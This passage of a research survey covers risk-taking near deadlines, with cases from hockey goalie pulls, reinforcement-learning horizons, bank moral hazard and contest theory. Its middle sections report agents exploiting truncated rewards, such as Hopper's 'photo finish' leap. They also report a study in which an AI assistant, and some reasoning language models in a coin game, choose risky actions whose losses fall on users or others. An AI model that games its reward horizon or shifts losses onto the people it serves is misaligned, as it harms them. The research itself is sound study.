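Many sports pose similar problems. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) gives the example of a baseball game tied in the bottom of the ninth inning, where the home team should maximise its chance of scoring at least one run, even if another approach would produce more runs on average. Ice hockey offers some of the best evidence on how people make these decisions, because coaches face the same choice many times a season and the league records when they act.

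Asness and Brown solve the hockey problem by backward induction in ten-second steps. In each step, one team scores, the other scores, or neither does. With both goalies on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in a step. When a team pulls its goalie, its chance roughly triples to 1.97%, and its opponent's rises more than sixfold to 4.30%. An early draft used 1.18% and 2.58% because of a data error, which the statistician Michael Lopez found.

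The model assigns 0 league points to a defeat in normal time, 2 to a win and 1.5 to a tie, because the overtime winner gets 2 points and the loser 1. In each state, it compares pulling the goalie now with waiting ten seconds, assuming the best decisions afterwards. Pulling adds 1.32 percentage points to the team's chance of scoring and 3.65 to its chance of conceding, so it is the better choice when scoring would gain the team more than about 2.8 times the points that conceding would lose. In the last ten seconds, pulling triples the chance of a tie for a team one goal down, and conceding again would still leave it with 0 points.

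In the corrected model, a team one goal down should pull its goalie with 6 minutes 10 seconds left. A team two goals down should do so with 13 minutes left and, if it then scores, put the goalie back until 6:10 remains. A team three goals down should pull its goalie with 23:40 left, during the second of the three periods.

The rates also show the risk a team takes by following this advice. Suppose a team is one goal down with 6:10 left. If it pulls the goalie at once, it has about a 29% chance of scoring the next goal before time runs out and a 62% chance of conceding it. If it waits until the final minute, the chances are about 23% and 31%. Pulling the goalie earlier doubles the chance of falling two behind in return for six more equalisers in every hundred games.

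Coaches have traditionally waited much longer. Beaudoin and Swartz, in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey* (2010), examined every game of the 2007–08 NHL season. They found that coaches typically pulled the goalie with about one minute left when down one goal, and about a minute and a half left when down two.

Beaudoin and Swartz compared particular strategies for pulling the goalie, using a simulator that included penalties and home advantage and running 150 million games for each situation. They didn't try to find a single best time to pull. In one case, the visiting team is a goal down with three minutes left and both teams have all their players. It earns an average of 0.253 points if it pulls the goalie at once and keeps the net empty until it equalises, compared with 0.205 under the coaches' usual practice. For a home team two goals down with six minutes left, the best strategy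 they tried earns an average of 0.080 points, compared with 0.051 under the usual practice.

Over an 82-game season, the earlier pulls were worth about 1 to 1.5 extra points to an average team, which can matter in a close league table. Asness and Brown estimate a larger gain of about four points, but they compare the best policy with never pulling the goalie.

According to the models, coaches wait too long to pull the goalie, but estimates of how much too long differ, partly because the best time depends heavily on how often teams score. In Asness and Brown's model, a team one goal down should pull its goalie about three minutes from the end if every scoring rate is doubled, and more than twelve minutes from the end if every rate is halved. Erkut's 1987 model used data from a higher-scoring era and gave best times of 2:50 from the end for low-scoring teams and 1:40 for high-scoring ones.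 With Erkut's rates, Asness and Brown's model gives 3:10 and 1:40, so most of the difference between the models' results comes from the data. Asness and Brown also found that the chance of scoring without a goalie would have to be 60% lower for one minute from the end to be the best time.

The best time to pull the goalie also depends on where the puck is. Zaman and Tan's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account* extends Asness and Brown's model by assuming that the coach knows where the puck will be for the next ten seconds and can't reverse a decision for about a minute. Under these assumptions, a team one goal down should pull the goalie as early as 9:10 from the end if the puck is near the opponent's goal, at 5:30 if it is in the middle of the rink, and only in the last ten seconds if it is near the team's own goal. A coach who keeps the goalie in past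 6:10 while the team is defending may therefore be making the right decision.

Since then, coaches have moved towards the models' advice. Teams one goal down pulled their goalies an average of 73 seconds from the end in 2013–14 and 106 seconds from the end in 2019–20. *Data is influencing the strategy behind pulling goaltenders* (Yost, 2018) reported pulls at around two minutes from the end in the opening weeks of the 2018–19 season, and linked the change to research that had begun to appear in public. Lambert (2026), a former NHL assistant coach, also credits analytics, and cites two and a half minutes as better than waiting for the final minute when a team is one goal down. For a two-goal deficit, he cites four to four and a half minutes. These times are still much later in the game than 6:10 and 13:00 from the end.

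The change shows in the share of NHL goals scored into an empty net, which rose from 2.4% in 2005–06 to 7.0% in the first quarter of the 2024–25 season, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*. Even before most of that rise, *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013) found that the scoring rate at the end of NHL games climbed to more than three times the game average, and suggested pulled goalies as a likely reason.

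Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) reports that about 15% of teams that were one goal down when they pulled the goalie went on to tie or win in normal time. This is almost exactly what Asness and Brown's rates imply for a pull 100 seconds from the end. The evidence for much earlier pulls is weaker because teams usually pulled the goalie in the last two minutes or so. The model assumes that rates measured mainly in that period would hold for six minutes or more, but tired attackers or better-prepared defenders could change them.

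Coaches therefore respond to the score as the theory predicts, but their timing differs from it. In the seven seasons that Hockey Graphs studied, teams trailing in the last two minutes pulled their goalie in 98% of games, and they generally did so earlier when they were further behind. But teams within two points of a playoff place, which had the most to gain from an extra point, pulled no earlier than others. This suggests that coaches were following a shared habit rather than calculating the best time from the value of a point.

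Coaches may also wait too long to pull the goalie because they fear blame. Asness and Brown argue that people notice a mistake more when it comes from doing something unusual than from doing nothing. A coach who pulls the goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism, while one who loses 2–1 after a conventional late pull can say the team came close. They also suggest that very early pulls could make games less entertaining by turning two-goal deficits into hopeless ones.

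### Scores with many possible values

Keeping track of the score is easy in football and hockey because the goal difference takes only a few values. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011), study the general problem of maximising the probability that total reward reaches a target. One of their examples shows how much knowing the running total can help. An agent first gains or loses 1 point with equal probability, then chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that gains 1 point or loses 2, again with equal probability. It succeeds if it finishes with at least zero. If it doesn't know the first result, it succeeds half the time whichever action it chooses. If it does, it can succeed 75% of the time by playing safe after a gain and gambling after a loss.

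Xu and Mannor prove that the agent needs to know nothing about the past beyond its state, the time and the running total. They also prove that choosing at random between actions never improves on the best fixed rule.

However, they show that the general problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks whether someone can pack items worth at least V without exceeding a weight limit W. Suppose an agent is offered the items one at a time. Accepting an item earns its value, but the agent avoids ruin with probability only 1/2 to the power of the item's weight. These probabilities multiply, so the weights add in the exponent. The agent can therefore earn at least V with probability at least 1/2 to the power W exactly when a suitable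 set of items exists.

The computation is difficult when the numbers are large. If rewards are small whole numbers, Xu and Mannor's algorithm is fast and works the same way as McMillen and Veloso's. The algorithm can also handle rewards of any value by rounding them to a grid. The resulting policy is at least as likely to reach the target as any policy is to reach a slightly higher target. A finer grid brings the two targets closer together but adds states to calculate.

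Learning algorithms can use the same method without listing every state. *R2L* (2025) includes in the agent's input how much more reward it needs to reach the threshold. Maximising the chance of reaching it then becomes a standard problem that existing reinforcement-learning algorithms can solve.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of objectives. Its method adds the accumulated reward, called *stock*, to the state. For each combination of state and stock, it keeps the whole probability distribution of future reward, while ordinary backward induction keeps only the average. A win-or-lose objective doesn't require the full distribution, because the chance of success is itself an average. Some other objectives do, because they can't be written as the average of a function of the final total.

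Their method can solve the threshold problem with a fixed horizon but can fail without one. Suppose an agent can either collect one point and stop, or wait and face the same choice again. It succeeds if its total ever rises above zero. The point counts for slightly less the later it is collected, but any positive amount is enough. At every step, waiting once more and then collecting is as good as collecting now. A method that looks one step ahead can therefore choose to wait every time and never collect the point. A deadline prevents this because waiting on the last step means failure.

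Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, with the stock as an input. A single trained agent could finish with various scores that the researchers chose in advance. Hitting a chosen score is different from maximising the chance of a win, but the experiment shows that a learning agent can use the running score to aim for a particular final result.

The objective determines what the agent has to remember. If the agent makes several attempts and only the best one counts, its target in each new attempt is the best result so far. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a problem with two attempts in which an agent that knows its current total but not its earlier result can't achieve the best possible average.

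An agent that relies on its running total must also be able to keep track of it after training. During training, the software supplies a reward at every step, but in actual use there may be nothing to supply it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses giving the agent a learned model of the rewards so that it can estimate its total. If the estimate is too low, the agent may gamble when it is ahead and should play safe.

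## Last actions whose bad consequences fall after the end

An agent that maximizes the sum of its rewards has no target to reach, so being behind gives it no reason to gamble. It may still act recklessly near the end, because the sum excludes any damage that comes later. Limited liability has a similar effect, because the agent doesn't bear the full amount of its worst losses.

### Jumping at the last moment

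Pardo and colleagues illustrate truncation with a problem they call Last Moment. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can never leave, and it gets a reward of -1 for every further step. The run ends after a fixed number of steps.

If the agent jumps with k steps left, it gains 1 and then loses 1 on each of the other k − 1 steps, for a total of 2 − k. Jumping is worth −8 with ten steps left, −1 with three, 0 with two and 1 with one. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump.

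The agent jumps because its sum leaves out the penalties that would follow. The jump involves no chance, and the agent isn't behind. If the sum included just two steps after the horizon, jumping at the last step would be worth −1 and the agent would never do it. Another common approach has no horizon but gives each reward slightly less weight than the one before. If each step reduces the weight by 1%, the endless penalties in B add up to −99, so jumping is worth −98 whenever the agent does it.

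An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't save the jump for the last step, so in any run of three steps or more it does best to stay in A throughout and earn nothing. In Queue of Cars, lacking this information only made the agent worse at its task, but here it also keeps the agent out of the trap.

### A robot that falls at the finish

The same thing happens in a more realistic task. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward, plus a bonus at each step for staying upright. A run ends early if the robot's body drops below 0.7 metres. Pardo and colleagues limited runs to 300 steps and again trained agents with and without the clock.

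The time-aware agents learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw themselves forward just before the time limit, a move the researchers call a "photo finish". The leap gains some extra distance. The agent would fall if the simulation continued, but by then it has collected all the rewards that count.

The agents without the clock did not learn to leap. Their training was also much less stable when later rewards counted in full, and some learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. Pardo and colleagues found a similar difference in stability across 19 simulated control tasks. Agents without the clock often kept pace at first but then stopped improving. As they got better, more of their runs lasted until the time limit, which worsened state aliasing.

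Whether the leap is a fault depends on the designer's purpose. In a race of exactly 300 steps it is good technique, like a sprinter's lunge for the line. But designers often want a robot that can keep going indefinitely, and limit the length of training runs only so that the agent experiences many starting positions. Pardo and colleagues say it is a common mistake to treat such limits as the real end of the task.

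Hiding the clock from the agent doesn't reliably prevent this behaviour, because other inputs can reveal the time. For example, a robot that moves at a steady speed could estimate how many steps remain from how far it has travelled.

### A floor under the agent's losses

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that can run out of resources before the horizon. The agent has a budget, b, which rises and falls with its rewards. If a loss uses up the whole budget, the run stops. The agent therefore never experiences a loss larger than its budget, and a reward of R counts as

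max(−b, R).

For example, an agent with a budget of 10 that suffers a loss of 100 records a loss of only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this the clipped reward. The value of an action a with budget b at time t is then

q(b, a) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) × v(b′),

where E is the average over the action's possible results. The sum runs over every budget b′ above zero that the agent might have next, P is the probability of reaching it, and v is the value of continuing from there. The researchers call the first term *limited liability* and the second *survival*. The limited-liability term makes risky actions look better than they are, because it cuts off their worst losses. The survival term favours safe actions, because an agent that runs out of budget earns nothing in later rounds.

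In their main example, an AI assistant is helping a user whose patience is limited. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it runs out. The assistant can choose between three kinds of answer:

- A vague request for more detail always earns 1.
- A moderate answer earns 10 with a probability of 90% and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7.
- An extreme, deeply detailed answer earns 10 with a probability of 95% and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

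Suppose one round is left and the budget is 10. The moderate answer's loss of 20 counts as 10, which raises its value to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The extreme answer's loss of 100 also counts as 10, which raises its value to 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The assistant therefore gives the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the user by an average of 2.5. The values at other budgets follow in the same way:

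| Budget with one round left | Value of moderate answer | Value of extreme answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 7 | 4.5 |

With a budget above 50, the assistant bears enough of the possible loss to prefer the moderate answer. The table also shows an effect that Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove in general. In the last round, an agent with a larger budget never has a higher expected gain than one with a smaller budget, and may have a lower one, because it has more to lose.

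Their Theorem 3 covers an agent whose budget is so small that any loss would use it up. If one action's average reward, counting every loss as zero, is far enough above the others', the agent chooses that action no matter how large its possible losses are. The required lead depends on how much reward the agent could still earn in later rounds. In the last round, the required lead is at most the budget.

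The theorem's condition is sufficient for reckless behaviour but not necessary. If losses count as zero, the extreme answer is worth 9.5 and the moderate one 9. With that difference of 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the assistant will give the extreme answer in the last round only if the budget is 0.5 or less, but in the table the assistant gives it at any budget below 50.

When many rounds remain, an agent with a small budget plays safe instead. By Theorem 1, it will choose the action most likely to keep it going for another round if that action's survival advantage is large enough. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the advantage needed shrinks as the horizon lengthens, because running out of budget forfeits more future reward.

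From a budget of 10, the assistant needs two successful extreme answers to get above 20, where a dissatisfied user no longer ends the conversation after a moderate answer. Two extreme answers carry about a 10% risk of ending it. Moderate answers earn 7 points a round on average, so this risk reduces the expected total by roughly 7 points with ten rounds left and 140 with 200 left. The assistant could instead reach 21 without risk by giving 11 vague answers, but each earns 6 points less than a moderate one, so it would give up 66 points in total. Vague answers are therefore the better choice only in a long conversation. In the researchers' exact solution, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer at low budgets somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

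An agent with a large enough budget ignores both considerations and takes the action with the best average. A budget that covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round is always enough, so the agent needs a smaller budget as the end approaches.

### Simulations and a test on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues solved three problems by backward induction for a range of budgets and horizons. They compared the best clipped total with the average total an agent would earn if it could never run out of budget and always took the best action. In the assistant problem, the clipped total was higher than this average when the budget was small and few rounds remained. With more rounds it was lower, because the agent gave up reward to stay safe. With large budgets the difference almost disappeared. A randomly generated problem with ten actions and 41 possible outcomes showed the same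 pattern.

The higher totals in short runs are not real gains. With one round left and a budget of 10, the extreme answer's clipped value to the assistant is 9, which exceeds the comparison value of 7, but its true value averages only 4.5, and someone else bears the difference.

The third problem is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, and the golden coin wins or loses the player $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money must stop. The silver coin is both safer and better on average, so an agent that had to bear its losses in full would never take the golden coin.

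With $1 and three rounds left, the player should still start with the golden coin if they can walk away from any debt. They then end with $6.875 on average, compared with $6.50 if they start with the silver coin. If someone else has to pay the debts, the golden-coin plan gains that person and the player a combined average of only $0.25, while taking the silver coin three times would gain them $3. With ten rounds left, the player should start with the silver coin. Taking it every time leaves them with $11, while starting with the golden coin leaves an average of $10, because half the time they miss the other nine rounds.

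The researchers gave this game to five language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other two were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the prompt, the researchers described the coins, told the model to maximise its expected returns and take as much time as it needed, and asked for its first choice.

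| Prompt | Three reasoning models | Two other models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds | Silver | Silver |
| Three rounds | Golden | Silver |
| Three rounds, with an instruction to answer fast | Silver | Not reported |

These answers fit the theory, since the models took the golden coin only in the short game and only after reasoning at length. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that an agent needs enough computation to notice that it can exploit the limit on its losses. They describe the test as qualitative and print one answer for each model and prompt.

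Some of the difference between the answers may also come from how the models interpreted the rules. The prompt says that play stops when the money runs out, but not whether the player still owes the other $9. Gemini 2.0 Flash assumed that a loss would leave it with −$9, which makes silver the right choice in a game of any length. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a bankrupt player as having zero in the three-round game but charged the full $10 loss in the ten-round game. If it had charged the full loss in both games, it would have chosen silver both times.

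### Gambling for resurrection

Economists have studied the same incentive in firms that owe money. *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers an owner who borrows and then chooses between two projects with the same cost and market value but different variances. The lenders receive at most what the firm owes and bear most of the loss if the project fails, so the owner has an option-like payoff and prefers the project with the higher variance. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can personally lose very little.

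Suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose between three invented projects:

| Project | Possible results | Owner's average | Lenders' average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 110 for certain | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Risky | 200 or 20, equally likely | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Risky and wasteful | 160 or 20, equally likely | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The owner prefers even the wasteful project to the safe one, because it moves 40 from the lenders to the owner and destroys only 20. This firm is solvent, since the safe project would repay its debts in full. If the safe project would return only 90, the incentive is stronger, because the owner would get nothing by playing safe and so would have nothing to lose by gambling. Economists call a risky attempt to recover from this position *gambling for resurrection*.

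Lenders can protect themselves if they anticipate the problem. Jensen and Meckling argue that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000, which helps explain why large firms don't finance themselves almost entirely with debt. Government deposit insurance weakens this check on banks, because depositors who know the government will repay them have little reason to care what the bank does with their money.

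The standard example is the US savings-and-loan crisis. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used deposits to make long-term, fixed-rate home loans. Robinson, in *Savings and Loan Crisis*, explains that when interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s, thrifts had to pay more to attract deposits but earned no more on their old mortgages. This nearly wiped out the industry's net worth.

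At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured their deposits had only $6.3 billion. Regulators let many of them stay open and relaxed their capital requirements. Under one rule, the owners of a new thrift could start with $2 million of their own money and hold $1.3 billion in assets within a year, which left their stake at about 0.15% of the total.

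Robinson says the insolvent thrifts followed a "go for broke" strategy. They offered rising interest rates to attract deposits and put the money into increasingly risky projects. If the projects succeeded, the thrifts would recover, and if they failed, the insurance fund and then taxpayers would pay. Thrifts' assets grew by 56% between 1982 and 1985, compared with 24% for banks. The FDIC puts the final cost of the crisis at about $160 billion, and Robinson puts the taxpayers' share at up to $124 billion.

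The increase from $25 billion to $160 billion reflects more than gambling. The lower figure covers only the thrifts that were already insolvent, of which there were 705 by 1985, and is based on the assumption that their debts exceeded their assets by 10%. But the crisis shows how a lender with no capital left could keep growing with insured deposits.

### Distressed banks that played safe

Most banks in trouble seem to behave differently. In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) studied US commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, two periods that each included a financial crisis. They classed a bank as distressed if it was in the lowest tenth on two measures: its equity (the owners' stake) as a share of its assets, and its Z-score, the number of standard deviations its profits would have to fall to use up that equity. The average failure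 rate was about 2%, and distressed banks were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to fail within three years.

On average, these banks reduced their borrowing and risk, whereas banks gambling for resurrection would have increased both. Outside the crisis years, they raised their equity over the following year by about 0.8% of assets relative to other banks, a large change given that their equity averaged only 4.3% of assets in the earlier period and 5.7% in the later one. In the earlier period they also reduced their assets by 8.3% and their deposits by 9.3% relative to other banks, and paid slightly lower interest on deposits. They cut dividends in both periods, so shareholders took out less money before any failure.

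Measures of risk also improved in the earlier period, as the Z-scores of distressed banks more than doubled and their earnings became less volatile. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected banks with unusually low Z-scores. The cuts to lending and dividends are therefore better evidence that the banks were trying to become safer.

The results could be misleading if the gamblers had failed before the year was over and dropped out of the data. When Ben-David and colleagues shortened the period to one quarter, the results were noisier but similar in size. They also found that banks that later failed had been cutting their assets, debts and staff too. These banks' equity fell because they took heavy losses and didn't replace the lost capital. The one sign of the older story was that in 1985–1994, the distressed banks that went on to fail paid higher deposit rates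 than those that survived.

*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019), an earlier version of the study, lists several reasons why a bank in trouble might play safe. Depositors and other lenders may withdraw their money if they see it taking risks, regulators may step in, and its managers may fear for their reputations. The bank may also have a valuable *franchise*, meaning the profits it can expect to earn if it stays open. This matches the survival term in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model. Shareholders of a bank with good prospects have a long horizon and a lot to lose from failure, while those of a hopeless bank have only the option to gamble.

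Regulation probably explains part of the caution, but not all of it. In 1991 Congress passed a law that required regulators to act early against weak banks. Distressed banks then rebuilt their equity more than 50% faster than before, but this didn't last into the later period. The results also hold without the banks that the law directly restricted.

The findings are consistent with the history of the thrifts, because the study covers commercial banks, which had stronger supervision. Most of the banks it calls distressed also had some equity left to protect, whereas the thrifts that bet everything had none. Ben-David and colleagues add that some distressed banks may well have gambled even though the average one did not, and that banks can take risks that don't appear in their accounts.

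Other evidence is mixed. The 2019 version cites Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen, who found that banks made their assets riskier after their share prices slumped. It also cites Baldursson and Portes, who found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners after the financial turmoil of August 2007. But another study it cites found that US banks that lost money when oil prices fell in 2014 responded by reducing their debts. Banks in trouble have an incentive to gamble for resurrection, but whether they act on it depends on what else their managers and owners stand to lose.

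### How a leader behaves

A threshold objective, a floor on losses and truncation can all make an agent reckless near the horizon. They differ in what they do to an agent that is doing well:

| Incentive | Agent in a weak position | Agent in a strong position |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold objective | Gambles to reach the target | Plays safe to protect its lead |
| Floor on losses | Gambles because someone else bears the worst losses | Takes the action with the best average |
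| Truncated sum of rewards | Takes gains whose costs come later | Takes gains whose costs come later |

A floor affects an agent only if a loss could make the agent reach it. The assistant in the last round behaves well once its budget reaches 100, and the owner of a firm that owes 20 instead of 100 gains nothing from choosing the risky project over the safe one. Truncation, however, can reward a bad last action no matter how many points the agent already has. An agent in Last Moment that has collected a million points still gains 1 by jumping at the last step.

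An agent with a threshold objective also ignores what happens after the horizon, so its cautious choice can be reckless in the longer run. Suppose a football team is one goal ahead in the last minute and a defender brings down an attacker who is about to score. The foul is the safe choice for this match because it protects the lead, but the defender is sent off and misses the next match.

An observer can test which incentive drives the agent by changing its margin while keeping the time left the same. An agent that gambles when behind and plays safe when ahead is responding to a threshold. If it acts the same way at every margin, the observer can extend the scoring past the original end. An agent that was exploiting truncation should then stop, as the agent in Last Moment does once its sum includes two more steps.

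## Rivals who respond: risk-taking in contests

The opponents in McMillen and Veloso's robot football never change tactics, and Asness and Brown's hockey model holds the other team's scoring rates fixed. Real rivals can react by taking risks of their own, copying the agent or giving up.

### Pay by rank

The economic theory of tournaments goes back to a 1981 paper by Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, use a version of their model in which two players each produce an output equal to their ability plus their effort plus luck. The player with the higher output wins the larger prize. If the players are equally able, the first wins with probability

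G(a₁ − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are their efforts and G(x) is the probability that the second player's luck exceeds the first player's by less than x.

Suppose the difference in luck between two players follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. A player who is 20 points behind wins 15.9% of the time. They could raise this to 30.9% either by scoring 10 more points through effort or by doubling the standard deviation to 40. For a player who is 20 points ahead, the same doubling cuts the chance of winning from 84.1% to 69.1%. According to Jacober and Santos-Pinto, Bronars (1986) was the first to treat risk as a deliberate choice in a tournament, and found that trailing players tend to choose high risk and leading players low risk.

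Players may also want risk when they are level, because it saves them effort. Suppose two equally able players compete for a prize of 100, and an effort of a costs a²/20. Each works harder until another unit of effort costs as much as it adds to their expected prize. With a standard deviation of 20, both choose an effort of about 20, which costs each 20. With a standard deviation of 40, effort has half as much influence on who wins, so both choose about 10, which costs each 5. Each wins half the time in either case, so after subtracting the cost of effort, they earn an average of 30 in the first contest and 45 in the second. Hvide showed in 2002 that players who can set their own risk as well as their effort may take as much risk as they can and make very little effort.

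Jacober and Santos-Pinto find that overconfident players can take less risk than realistic ones, because they think they have a lead to protect. Suppose each player wrongly believes they are 20 points better than the other. Both expect to win 84.1% of the time in the less random contest and 69.1% in the more random one, so both choose low risk. They put in an effort of about 12, compared with 10 for players who judge themselves correctly and choose high risk.

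### When both sides choose their risk

If two rivals' results are independent, the variance of the margin between them is the sum of their own variances. Suppose a leader is 3 points ahead with one unit of time left, and each side can choose a volatility of 1 or 2 at no cost to its average result. The leader then wins with these probabilities:

| | Trailing player plays safe | Trailing player takes risks |
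|---|---|---|
| Leader plays safe | 98.3% | 91.0% |
| Leader takes risks | 91.0% | 85.6% |

In this simple case, the leader should play safe and the trailing player should take risks, whatever the other does. The rival's freedom to respond still makes the lead less secure, because the leader can't cancel the trailing player's risk by being careful.

Anderson and Cabral (2007) show in *Go for broke or play it safe?* that a similar pattern arises without a deadline. Two players compete indefinitely, and each receives a continuous income that depends on how far ahead they are. Their choices affect the variance of the margin but not its average movement. In an *equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The model has one in which patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

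Income in this model has an upper and a lower limit. A player far ahead already earns close to the maximum, so a larger lead would add little, while losing the lead would greatly reduce their income. A player far behind earns close to the minimum and has little more to lose. Patience matters because these gains and losses lie in the future.

When the players are close together, both may choose risk, unless they are competing for a fixed prize, where volatility that helps one side must hurt the other. Suppose two firms earn 2 each when their products are equally good, because they compete on price, while a firm far ahead earns 10 and its rival 1. Moving from level to an equal chance of being far ahead or far behind raises each firm's average income from 2 to 5.5, so both want volatility. Cabral and Anderson (2004) note in the working-paper version that a dominant player then emerges quickly.

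*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in an endless research race picks a safe technology and the laggard picks a risky one.

### A follower who can give up

Staying in a contest usually takes effort or money, so a competitor who is far behind may prefer to quit. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) adds the option to quit. The title refers to a long, desperate throw in American football.

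Two players compete for a single prize, and each can see the other's progress. Each pays a running cost until they drop out, and cannot return. While in the contest, a player chooses between a safe action, which makes steady progress of 1 per unit of time, and a risky action, whose progress is volatile and may be faster or slower on average. The contest can end at any moment, with a constant probability per unit of time, and whoever is ahead then takes the prize.

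A follower who stays in the contest always takes the risky move, no matter how low its average return. If the follower played safe, the leader could play safe too, and the gap would never change. The follower would then keep spending resources with no chance of winning, so quitting would be better.

The leader's choice depends on how good the risky move is, which gives three kinds of equilibrium:

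- If the risky move is no faster on average than the safe action, the leader always plays safe.
- If it is somewhat faster, the leader plays safe with a small lead but takes the risky move when the follower is close to quitting.
- If it is much faster, both players always take it.

As an example, suppose the leader wins at a rate of 0.2 per month and the prize is worth 20 months of costs. Players discount the future at 5% a month, and the risky move has a volatility of 1. Solving Liu's equations gives:

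| Average monthly progress with the risky move | When the leader takes it | Gap at which the follower quits |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Never | 0.78 |
| 0 | Never | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | Never | 1.61 |
| 1 | Never | 2.03 |
| 1.1 | When at least 1.61 ahead | 2.46 |
| 1.25 | Always | 2.88 |

In the first row, the risky move sets the follower back, on average, twice as fast as the safe move would advance them. A follower who is 0.7 behind still takes it, because a lucky run is the only way to catch up. A worse risky move makes the follower quit sooner but doesn't make them play safe. If the risky move had no volatility, the follower would quit as soon as they were slightly behind.

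When the risky move averages 1.1, a leader with a small lead plays safe because the extra 0.1 doesn't justify the risk of being overtaken. A leader whose lead is close to 2.46 takes the risk, because a little good luck would drive the follower out and make victory certain, while bad luck would still leave the leader well in front. Liu calls this a preemptive motive. In this example, the leader takes the risky move at every margin only if that move is at least 22% faster than the safe action.

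Liu proves that these equilibria are the only ones that satisfy the standard equations for this kind of game, but leaves open whether other equilibria exist.

In an extended version of the model, the follower can also win, at a lower rate than the leader, and the organiser may give the loser part of the prize money. The organiser wants a success as soon as possible, so it wants both players to stay in. Giving the winner all the prize money is best only when the budget is small.

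Suppose the leader succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per month, the follower succeeds at 0.05, and staying in costs each of them 1 per month. With an almost equal split, each player receives about half the budget when either succeeds, which happens at a rate of 0.25 per month. Above a budget of 20, both players stay in however the organiser divides the money. Above 8, an almost equal split brings each player more than the monthly cost, so neither ever quits. Between 5 and 8, no split can keep a distant follower in forever, and a single large prize delays quitting the most. Below 5, even the leader can't cover the cost.

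This advice depends on Liu's assumption that players either work at a fixed rate or quit. In Lazear and Rosen's model, players choose how hard to work, and almost equal prizes would give them little reason to make an effort.

Quitting also occurs in contests with a fixed deadline. In Chen and Liu (2025), *Chasing Contests*, a leader needs one more breakthrough and a chaser needs two. Each chooses only whether to keep working and can't switch to a riskier method. A chaser who hasn't made the first breakthrough by a certain time gives up before the deadline, because the chance of making both in the time left no longer justifies the effort.

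### Copying the leader

Rivals' results are often correlated. Two sailing boats on the same side of a course get the same wind, and two laboratories testing the same material succeed or fail together. If two rivals take the same gamble, their results may vary widely while the margin between them stays the same. A leader who wants to protect the lead may therefore do better to copy a rival's gamble than to avoid risk.

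*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models a race in which each player chooses between two research paths in every period. Players on the same path either both advance one step or both stay put, while players on different paths succeed or fail independently.

Suppose the leader is one step ahead with one round left. Path A succeeds 50% of the time and path B 40%. The trailing player draws level only by succeeding when the leader fails, which has these probabilities:

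| | Leader takes A | Leader takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing player takes A | 0% | 30% |
| Trailing player takes B | 20% | 0% |

If the leader is certain to take the better path, the trailing player should take the worse one. But if the trailing player is certain to do that, the leader should take the worse path too. So both need to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the leader takes path A 60% of the time and the trailing player takes it 40% of the time. The trailing player then draws level 12% of the time.

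The leader then advances 46% of the time and the trailing player 44%, so the lead grows slightly on average. Cabral proves that the same thing happens in an endless race when the leader is far enough ahead and the paths are almost equally good. The trailing player gives up some average progress to take a different path from the leader. If one path is much better, both players take it.

The order of moves can matter a great deal. In the example, a leader who sees the trailing player's choice before moving can copy it and be certain of staying ahead. If the trailing player sees the leader's choice before moving, they can always take the other path.

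Cabral's result also depends on there being only two players. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader's best strategy is to *cover* the other boat, staying close enough to get the same conditions. With more boats, the best strategy is much more complicated. A leader who follows one rival to the left of the course, for example, can't also follow another to the right.

### Several prizes and the risk of finishing last

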